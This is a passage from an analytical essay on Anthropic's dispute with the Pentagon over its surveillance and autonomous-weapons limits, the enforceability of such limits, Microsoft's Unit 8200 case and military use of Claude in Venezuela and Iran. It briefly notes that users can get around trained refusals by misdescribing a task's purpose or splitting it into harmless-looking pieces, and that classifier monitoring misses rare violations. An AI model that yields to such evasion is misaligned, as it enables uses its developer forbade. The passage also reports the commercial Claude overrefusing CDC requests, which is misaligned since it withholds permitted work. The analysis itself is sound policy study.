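The two limits also seem to apply to every customer. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court, states that the company has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, and even the Pentagon's exceptions left these two limits in place. Anthropic's other restrictions are more like default settings. In 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable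 for the agency's work. It never treated the Pentagon's request about autonomous weapons as that kind of problem.

Keeping the limits cost Anthropic a lot. The Pentagon cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic told the District Court that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused, so Amodei knew more than one contract was at risk. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which a bargainer who was bluffing would have been less likely to do, since the Pentagon might accept.

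The Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* treats the refusal as evidence about the company's character. Its writer would not have chosen this issue for a stand but was encouraged that Anthropic would make one at all. A less flattering reading is that refusing also had benefits. Michael accused Anthropic of leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who dislike President Trump. The Inquirer also suggested the stance could attract idealistic engineers before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. These benefits make the refusal weaker evidence of conviction, but they would have to be very large to outweigh a loss of billions.

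Both limits are hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic publishes its general usage policy, but the exact wording of its Pentagon contract was not public when the dispute began. Outsiders learned how much the terms had changed through leaks, and later through a 346-page court filing that Dellinger posted with the emails. If the two sides had quietly signed a compromise in January, the public might never have known what changed.

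### A limit of principle and a limit of reliability

Changes in the facts would affect the two limits differently. The surveillance limit rests mainly on principle, because no improvement in Claude would answer Amodei's objection about democratic values. But his supporting argument, that the law has not caught up with AI, depends on the current state of the law. If Congress banned the analysis of bulk data on Americans, the limit would become redundant. If Congress expressly authorised it, the limit would face its hardest test so far, because Anthropic could no longer say that the law had merely lagged behind and would have to rely on the objection about democracy alone.

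An argument from rights gives no obvious reason to protect only Americans, but they are a natural focal point for this bargain. US surveillance law already treats them differently from foreigners abroad, so both sides knew where that line ran. The word "mass" is much less clear. Schelling compared this sort of weakness to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little further, and no step is clearly different from what his parents have just allowed. An agency could widen its searches of bulk data in similarly small steps.

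The weapons limit rests mainly on reliability. Anthropic's reasons for it were unreliable models and missing guardrails, and both could stop applying, perhaps soon. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported Judge Gregory Katsas's remark at the appeals court hearing in May that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". He was questioning whether the Pentagon could rely on a supplier's future models, but such rapid change is just as much a problem for a limit based on what present models can do.

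A limit that can lapse may still be a red line in the meantime, depending on what would lift it. If Anthropic would allow autonomous weapons after Claude passed a demanding test, the customer can't get them by offering more money, and the limit fits the strict definition until then. If Anthropic would allow them once the Pentagon had pressed hard enough, and cite reliability as the reason, the limit was always a carve-out. An outsider could tell these apart if Anthropic had published the test in advance. Its February statement doesn't give an error rate, name anyone who would judge the result, or specify what the model must be compared with, such as a trained soldier or the automatic defences that ships already carry. The Pentagon would hold much of the relevant evidence, since only the armed forces can test a weapon under realistic conditions.

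Judged by lost business, the surveillance limit also looks more like a red line than the weapons limit does. If Amodei's leaked memo is right that only a phrase about bulk data still divided the two sides near the end, they had more or less settled the weapons wording, and Anthropic gave up the deal over surveillance. Nobody knows whether it would have given up the deal over the weapons limit alone.

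### Did Anthropic offer exceptions by telephone?

Michael alleges that Anthropic proposed to waive the weapons limit case by case, over the telephone. If true, this would bear on whether the limit was a red line. His memorandum of 2 March mentioned only an "approval role". Three weeks later, he explained the phrase in a declaration for the District Court, stating that Anthropic's leaders had said at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines.

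The press accounts all mention a telephone call but differ on much else. Albergotti, who broke the story, put the exchange in early December and described hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. The Inquirer put the meeting in January, described a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, and gave a defence official's paraphrase of Amodei's reply: "You could call us and we'd work it out". Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team conceded that missile defence might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

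Discrepancies like these are normal when people retell a meeting. Albergotti published the story on 24 February, before the designation or any lawsuit, so Michael didn't invent it for the judge. But Anthropic's spokesman flatly denied it, and pointed out that every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

The court record supports neither side fully. Judge Rita Lin's account of the facts cites only Michael's own declaration for the offer, and that declaration attributes the remark to "Anthropic leadership" without saying who made it. The emails between Michael and Amodei began on the same day as the meeting, and Lin's description of them mentions no such condition. She concluded that nothing in the evidence before her showed Anthropic seeking operational control beyond its usage policy, but she didn't find that the conversation never happened. The D.C. Circuit ruled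 for the Pentagon, but the reasons it gives at the start of its opinion don't include the telephone call.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The spokesman's point about drafts is about what Anthropic wrote, while Michael is complaining about something somebody said. An executive asked about an unexpected scenario could have improvised an answer about calling, and Anthropic's lawyers could then have drafted a proper exemption. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the spokesman's denial was too sweeping.

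The two versions affect the weapons limit differently. A written exemption for missile defence narrows the rule but keeps it a rule, and an officer can read it in advance. An exception by telephone turns the rule into a standard, which Anthropic would have 90 seconds to apply. Lin described the alleged offer as permission for an exception, and it would have allowed the Pentagon more than a flat ban. A commander might still find it worse than a flat ban, because he can plan around a tool he knows he can't use. It would also make the weapons limit look less like a red line, since Anthropic would have kept the power to waive it for a customer it found convincing.

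### Do the concessions weaken the two limits that remained?

Anthropic gave up a great deal before it refused. Michael says the old terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, and he thought such terms suited an insurance company better than an army. A customer who has seen pages of restrictions dropped can reasonably expect the last two to be dropped as well. In this view, the concessions weakened the remaining limits by showing the Pentagon that pressure works.

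The concessions also showed which limits Anthropic cared about most, which outsiders could not have learned if it had refused every change. Anthropic faced the same demand on all its restrictions at once, yielded on most of them, and accepted serious harm to keep two. Most of the ones it dropped had looked adjustable from the start, since its first government exceptions, in 2024, already depended on the agency and the task. This seems the better reading of the record, but it only shows how Anthropic ranked its limits under this particular pressure. A reader of the 2024 terms could not have predicted which two it would keep, because the ban on designing weapons looked as firm as the ban on domestic surveillance.

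The government drew a different lesson, and its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A clear red line reassures the other side only if no others will follow, and Anthropic had no way to prove that none would. Its restrictions on the Pentagon had been shrinking for two years, which is evidence in its favor. But it drew the surveillance line because AI had made an old practice more powerful, and the next model could do the same for another practice and give Anthropic reason to draw a new line.

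### An OpenAI clause and Google's old pledge

The sentence added to OpenAI's contract to bar the Pentagon from intentionally using its system to surveil Americans looks like a carve-out on most of the tests. The two sides added it only after a widespread backlash to the deal, and Sam Altman approached Michael about it himself, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The sentence is part of one customer's contract, the same two parties can amend it again, and OpenAI gained business with the agreement instead of losing any. It is more visible than Anthropic's limits, because OpenAI published the wording. Reopening a carve-out can also make it stricter, as it did here.

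Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons passes nearly every test. It was public, principled and general, and Google gave up business for it. Anyone applying these tests in 2019 would have called it a red line, yet Google deleted it in 2025. Its weakness was that Google could waive it at any time, although no customer could. The tests can therefore identify a limit that a customer can't pay to remove, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the developer will change its mind.

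### Where the distinction blurs

Anthropic's last days of bargaining don't fit neatly into either category. Michael wasn't alone in thinking that an agreement was close in March. Many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). Lin thought the record plausibly suggested that the government would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. A company can negotiate the wording of a red line without moving the line, but when the wording includes a term as loose as "mass", changing it may move the line too.

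## Can a developer detect or stop a forbidden use?

A developer can insist on a limit in negotiations and still not know whether the customer keeps to it. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how little Anthropic could see or do after supplying the Pentagon with Claude Gov, its models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

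Anthropic supplied the evidence for this, and it had a motive to play down its own power because the Pentagon had justified the supply chain risk designation partly by claiming the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the government had an equally strong motive to contest the evidence and didn't rebut it. By August it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access. The facts that helped Anthropic in court also mean its two red lines depended on the Pentagon's willingness to respect them.

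### What Anthropic could see and change

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version of these safeguards, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. It cannot block a request or change the model's answer, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the scores.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to go through purchased location data on everyone in Ohio, which Anthropic's surveillance limit would presumably forbid. The software might score those prompts as risky, but the scores would go into a log that Anthropic can't open. Anthropic would still believe that the Pentagon was keeping to the terms and would have no evidence of a breach to show a court.

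If a whistleblower told Anthropic about the analysis, the company still couldn't stop it. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A version that refused the Ohio analysis would therefore reach the analyst only if the Pentagon accepted it.

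Anthropic can still ask its business partners how Claude is being used, but that has turned out to be risky. According to Emil Michael, an Anthropic executive brought up Claude's use in an overseas military operation in a remark to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Michael didn't identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, but his memorandum listed the remark among the reasons for the designation. A supplier that can't see the logs has to ask questions to find out about a breach, and in this case the Pentagon treated a question as a sign of hostility.

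The Pentagon has good reasons to keep suppliers out of its logs. Prompts on a classified network would reveal what the military is looking for and where it plans to act, and each company employee who could read them would be another possible source of leaks. An enemy could also target a remote off switch. These reasons would apply even to a supplier the Pentagon trusted completely, so a developer can't expect to gain full visibility just by being more cooperative.

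### OpenAI's cloud, filters and cleared staff

OpenAI defended its February agreement by arguing that its red lines were more enforceable than Anthropic's because it deploys only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software running and has security-cleared staff involved. It said this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who directs the study of government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the safety software may be the most meaningful protection available, because it can prevent a forbidden use while a contract only provides a remedy afterwards. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to letting Anthropic constrain its use of AI, then apparently gave OpenAI considerable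 control over how its models work in practice.

How much control OpenAI has depends on details it hasn't published. When a model runs on a server, every request passes through a point where software can record or block it. Whoever controls that point can see which account sent the request, when, and what it said. In a cloud deployment, that may not be the developer. Outside cloud providers were also involved in deploying Claude Gov, and Anthropic saw nothing. Even with full access to the server, OpenAI couldn't track an answer after it left. It couldn't tell from a list of coordinates whether an officer would check them or a program would pass them to a drone.

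The classifiers in OpenAI's safety software could plausibly notice someone uploading thousands of Americans' travel records. They would have more trouble with rare violations. Suppose a military network sends a million prompts a day, and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest would flag 90 forbidden prompts and about 10,000 permitted ones. If it automatically blocked every prompt it flagged, the Pentagon would lose about 10,000 lawful requests a day. If it only flagged them, someone with a clearance would have to read about 110 flagged prompts to find each real breach.

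OpenAI's cleared staff could do some of that reading, and they might learn things that no prompt contains, such as what a project is for. But cleared staff normally get access only to what they need for their jobs. An engineer helping one command install the system may never hear what another command does with it. An engineer who saw a breach could not lawfully describe classified details to uncleared colleagues or the public. The government grants the clearances and can withdraw them.

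Even if OpenAI saw a breach, it might not have the right to block it. The contract's permission for all lawful purposes may override the filters, and Tillipman takes the January strategy memorandum as a sign that the Pentagon would argue that it does. When Sam Altman spoke to staff in early March, he did not suggest that the Pentagon had to accept the filters. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would want them "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. By his account, the filters will last as long as OpenAI's models are enough better than the alternatives for the Pentagon to tolerate the annoyance.

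### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a technology company enforcing a limit against a military customer involves Microsoft and Israel. The case concerns cloud storage as well as AI, and the customer was a foreign government. But Microsoft had a clear rule and ran the servers, so it was better able to enforce its limit than most AI developers are on a classified network.

Reporters raised the subject before Microsoft did. An Associated Press investigation, described by Fortune, found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. It could then cross-check that intelligence with its own targeting systems.

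Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm. On 15 May 2025, it said that after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

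On 6 August the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure since 2022. Neither of the blind spots described above could explain this, because the calls were on Microsoft's own servers. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the findings. Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure for "an entire population's phone calls". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it is unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), intelligence sources also said that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes and identify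 targets.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and confirmed that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

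The reviewers did not open the stored files, because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content. They worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft could have cut the customer off at any time, but did so only about seven weeks after the newspaper told it what to investigate, and roughly three years after the storage reportedly began.

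The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and many of its agreements with the ministry, including Office and Windows licences, stayed in force. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision "an important first step" and asked for a review of all Microsoft's business with the Israeli authorities. Berger points out that it is hard to know where such a review should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, not just to hosting it, it is unclear why the objection wouldn't extend to Word and Excel.

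The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, which its terms forbade, but probably not the surveillance itself. Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off, had backed up the data and had lost no operational capability. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Guardian's sources also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. The episode did inconvenience the ministry, since its technology units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

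Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left Covington's findings unchanged after Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company promised earlier checks on national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, clearer guidance for employees and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It also said it would review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. These steps all depend on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and reporting it, and none involves looking at what customers store.

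That may have been part of what went wrong. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder reports that the investigation examined whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's report does not mention the departure or these questions. The digital rights group EFF, which had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings, complained that the public was left to infer the connection.

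OpenAI's plan to rely on cleared staff has the same problem. The employees who work most closely with a military customer know the most about what it does, but they may also share its aims, depend on its goodwill for their clearances, and be unable to tell headquarters what they know.

Microsoft's invoices helped it confirm the Guardian's story because thousands of terabytes of storage stand out on a bill. An AI developer might get a similar hint about mass surveillance, since running a model over millions of people's records takes a lot of computing, which would also be billed. Billing records would be almost no help in detecting violations of the weapons limit, because a request to choose a target could be only a few lines long.

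### Limits trained into the model

A developer that can't monitor its model after delivery can still try to shape the model's behavior beforehand. During training, the developer has the model answer many requests, scores the answers against a set of principles, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting habit of refusing some requests is part of the model, so it works even on a network the developer can't reach. Use alone doesn't weaken the habit, because a deployed model doesn't change as people use it.

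A user can still get around a model's training to refuse forbidden uses by misdescribing the purpose or by splitting the task into pieces that look harmless. Training can also make a model refuse too much, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic's phrase "refuse less" and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed OpenAI document that The Intercept obtained don't give a number, and a single number would be hard to interpret without knowing which requests were refused. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 1,000 military prompts in a test. If those 20 are the only ones that ask it to run an autonomous weapon or track Americans in bulk, the limits are working perfectly. If they are questions about explosives in a translated report, the model has frustrated the analyst without stopping anything it was meant to stop.

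A useful measurement would therefore need separate refusal rates for two sets of prompts, one of ordinary military work and one of uses the developer says it excludes. The second set would also need versions that hide the user's purpose, as someone trying to evade a limit would. The Pentagon's tests before deployment could include all this, but Lin's order describes how those tests work without giving their results, so an outsider can't tell from it how often Claude Gov refuses a request that crosses either of Anthropic's red lines.

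Anthropic's public account of how it trains Claude doesn't settle the matter. In January 2026 it published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A model trained this way might well object to surveilling a whole population.

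But the constitution doesn't have to apply to the models the military uses. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) notes that it says Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also told TIME that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri calls this an extraordinary admission, because the right to refuse disappears where ethical concerns matter most.

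Abiri goes a little further than the evidence when he says that the constitution does not govern the military's version of Claude. "Wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that Anthropic trained Claude Gov on much of the same text and changed only the parts that made it unhelpful with classified work. Anthropic would also have sensible reasons to use a different document for intelligence analysts, who need help with subjects that a public chatbot should avoid. But outsiders can't check which parts of the constitution Anthropic kept. Abiri is right that Anthropic relied on its contract, not the constitution, in the February dispute. The published constitution would be an unreliable guide for a customer who wanted to know what Claude Gov would refuse.

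### Termination, damages and publicity

If a developer discovers a breach, its options depend on the kind of contract it has. Tillipman explains the main kinds in Washington Technology. She argues that suppliers routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that the question is what they agreed to and under which rules.

| How the government gets the model | Where the limits on use come from |
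| --- | --- |
| Commercial purchase under the ordinary federal rules | The supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, unless it agrees to change them |
| Addition to an existing software licence | The terms of the existing licence |
| Order under a master agreement with the General Services Administration | The terms that agency negotiated, which the ordering agency usually cannot override |
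| Individually negotiated federal contract | Whatever the parties negotiate, through a slower and more formal process |
| "Other transaction", a flexible agreement often used for prototypes | Whatever the parties negotiate, outside the ordinary federal rules |

When a developer sells an ordinary commercial product, its usage policy is thus part of the deal from the start, whereas in an "other transaction" it has to bargain for each restriction. The Pentagon used other transactions for its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is partly why so much depended on the negotiations. The January memorandum's "any lawful use" requirement also weakens the developer's position in commercial purchases, because officials must replace the default terms that would otherwise favour the supplier.

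How a dispute proceeds also depends on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, the supplier usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim, and usually gets money if it wins. A supplier that objects to surveillance might therefore have to keep supporting it for months or years. That procedure does not apply automatically to other transactions, so a developer with such an agreement has only the dispute process and termination rights it negotiated. If its model reaches the military through a contractor like Palantir, its main claim may be against the contractor, under a separate commercial agreement.

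**Termination** is the remedy OpenAI mentions. It says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms, but it hasn't published the clauses on notice, the government's chance to correct a breach, or disputes. Termination also comes after the breach and ends the permitted uses along with the forbidden one. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave. She calls leaving OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply. She is right about the contract, but she underrates the filters if they work as OpenAI describes.

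Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may find it hard to withdraw its model from military use. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. According to Abiri, US Central Command was still using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. This did not defy his order, because he had given the Pentagon six months to phase them out, but it shows that a model can stay in use after the relationship has broken down. Anthropic can't switch off a deployed model, so ending the contract would have meant asking the Pentagon to stop running it.

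**Damages** are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Courts normally base them on what the breach cost the party that sued. If the Pentagon used Claude to monitor Americans, most of the harm would fall on the people it monitored, who didn't sign the contract. Anthropic might lose customers or staff if the story came out, but it would have trouble putting a figure on that loss. Washington Technology notes that OpenAI generally couldn't sue on behalf of people whose Fourth Amendment rights the government had violated, and could only argue that the government broke its promise to OpenAI. To prove its case, a company might also need classified records that the government would refuse to produce.

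**Publicity** has the best record of the three. It led Microsoft to act against Unit 8200, and a public backlash led OpenAI and the Pentagon to add two sentences on surveillance to their contract within days. It is more effective against published terms than secret conduct, because a developer can freely criticise a clause but can't lawfully reveal a classified operation. Other people may reveal it, as the Guardian's intelligence sources did, but they take a serious legal risk.

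Speaking out also hurt Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company mainly for criticising it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment. Her ruling gives some protection to a developer that argues with the Pentagon about what AI should do. But it came six months after the punishment, and few suppliers would want to rely on it.

### Can a clause work if nobody enforces it?

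Contractual limits can still prevent some forbidden uses, even if Anthropic never sees the prompts. People keep many promises that nobody checks, and armed forces employ large numbers of lawyers to see that officials follow rules. A programme manager who wants to build a tool for analysing Americans' phone locations will probably have to ask a lawyer whether the licence allows it. If the contract plainly forbids it, the lawyer can easily say no, and the manager has to find another model or give up.

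The clause also makes a forbidden use harder to organise. An official who decides to ignore the clause needs colleagues to go along, and any of them can cite it to object. If the project later comes to light, an inspector or a congressional committee can use the same text to show that the officials involved had agreed not to do what they did. The clause hinders a forbidden use before it begins, while the court remedies come months or years afterwards.

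The Pentagon's behaviour supports this argument. Its negotiators traded drafts with Anthropic for three months, reportedly until only a single phrase about bulk data was in dispute. They would have had little reason to do this if they expected everyone to ignore the result. Michael's complaint about having to telephone Anthropic for exceptions also implies that officers would follow the rule rather than break it out of Anthropic's sight. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could tamper with the model, and some officials may have objected to the limits on principle without expecting to obey them.

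Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but Unit 8200 reportedly stored a population's phone calls on Microsoft's servers anyway. The unit's officers may never have read the terms, which were standard for every Azure customer. A limit that the Pentagon's lawyers had negotiated would be harder to overlook. But an analyst who uses Claude inside Palantir's software might still not know about it, because they have no reason to know what Anthropic's contract says.

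The argument is also much stronger for clear limits than for vague ones. An honest lawyer will block a use that the contract plainly forbids. But the same lawyer can honestly say that searching one city's phone data isn't "mass" surveillance, and the lawyer works for the client that wants to run the search. A vague limit can therefore end up covering less even if everyone acts in good faith. Tillipman makes the general point that the government is often the only party interpreting such terms at the moment of use.

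A contract could reduce this problem by letting someone other than the developer check for violations. Claude Gov already records risk scores. The Pentagon's inspector general, or an auditor with a security clearance and the trust of both sides, could read a sample of the high-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only whether they broke the terms. Anthropic would learn no operational details and could not shut the model off, so most of the Pentagon's objections to a supplier monitoring its use would not apply. The reviewer would miss prompts that the software scored as harmless, and would need some guidance on what "mass" means. No contract wording published so far provides for such a review, though the redacted section on oversight in OpenAI's contract might.

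## How much of warfare do the permitted uses leave open?

An army could keep to both of Anthropic's limits and still use Claude in most of what it does. Claude may find a target, rank it against others, suggest a bomb and assess the legal case for dropping it, as long as a person then approves the strike. The surveillance limit protects only about 5 per cent of the world's people. Critics conclude that the developers have prohibited uses that are rare or still hypothetical while permitting the ones that already kill people.

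In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, points to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli military systems that reportedly generated very long lists of targets for a human to approve. They fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon, but he says they have "automated, essentially, the targeting element".

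The gaps in the two limits can also combine. Intelligence sources said that Israeli officers used Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls to prepare air strikes. If the Pentagon had Claude search a similar archive of calls from a foreign city for people to bomb, and an officer approved each name, the Pentagon would breach neither limit.

### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*, Anthropic would not confirm or deny it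 and said only that every use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies.

No public account explains what Claude did. It may have summarised documents or helped to plan the assault. Neither would have crossed Anthropic's two limits, because soldiers carried out the raid and the people they were watching were mostly Venezuelans. International lawyers have argued about whether the raid was legal, but the limits don't depend on an operation's purpose.

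The raid became part of the contract dispute because someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about it. Accounts of the question differ. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026), an employee asked a counterpart how the military had used Claude. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic contacted Palantir "to raise concerns". Scientific American reports that an executive asked whether the raid had involved Claude, and adds that Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval.

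This is apparently the overseas operation in the court papers. Amodei had not objected to it, and Emil Michael agreed it was permitted. Their dispute was over whether a supplier should have asked.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the US government broke with Anthropic. Claude was still running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System.

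CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how officers use the software to carry out an attack. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. US Central Command was using 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An officer selects one, and Maven compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

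Language models, which came later, let an analyst question the system in plain English. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections or propose courses of action. An anonymous official estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Much of this description comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, so it is a better guide to what the product is meant to do than to how well it worked in Iran.

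According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, Maven suggested hundreds of targets in the campaign, supplied their coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes. It is less clear how much of this Claude did. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude's job was to scan and summarise relevant documents, and thinks language models were still a long way from making targeting decisions.

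US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said in a federal lawsuit that it had also used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran. xAI has no known exclusions for the Pentagon, while Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business over two exclusions. The military used both Claude and Grok in the same bombing campaign, so Anthropic's limits made no visible difference in this kind of work. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped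 using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. AP (2026) established from satellite images that the school stood within the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. It had been part of the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Other counts differ slightly. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, gives at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

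American responsibility is nearly as well established, although President Trump has denied it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). The investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly (Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)). Just Security notes that the Guard's buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the legal argument is about the school building. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November.

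Everything known about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters:

- Officers at Central Command built the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The Washington Post (2026) found sources who also blamed an intelligence error.
- One analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but the people developing targets never learned of it, according to AP.
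- The targeting platform carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Maven put the site on its list of recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. This comes from Bloomberg's investigation, which EconoTimes summarises.

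In March, Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had compiled the target list over many years. Bloomberg's later account partly contradicts this, but both could be mostly right. In both accounts, people failed to record that a Guard building had become a school. In Bloomberg's, the software then passed on the old label as a recommendation, and reviewers trusted it more than an old label deserved. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence its software was at fault, which would be narrowly true if Maven had correctly processed a false record.

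Nobody has shown that Claude was involved in the strike. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it. He said such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

Amodei interprets the limits correctly, since a person approved the strike, as far as anyone knows, and the victims were not Americans. An unlawful attack would presumably breach any contract that requires lawful use, but that restraint would come from the laws of war, which bound the Pentagon before it bought any AI. With this answer, Amodei also concedes most of the critics' point, because Claude could help select a school full of children as a target without breaching either limit.

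### One target every 86 seconds

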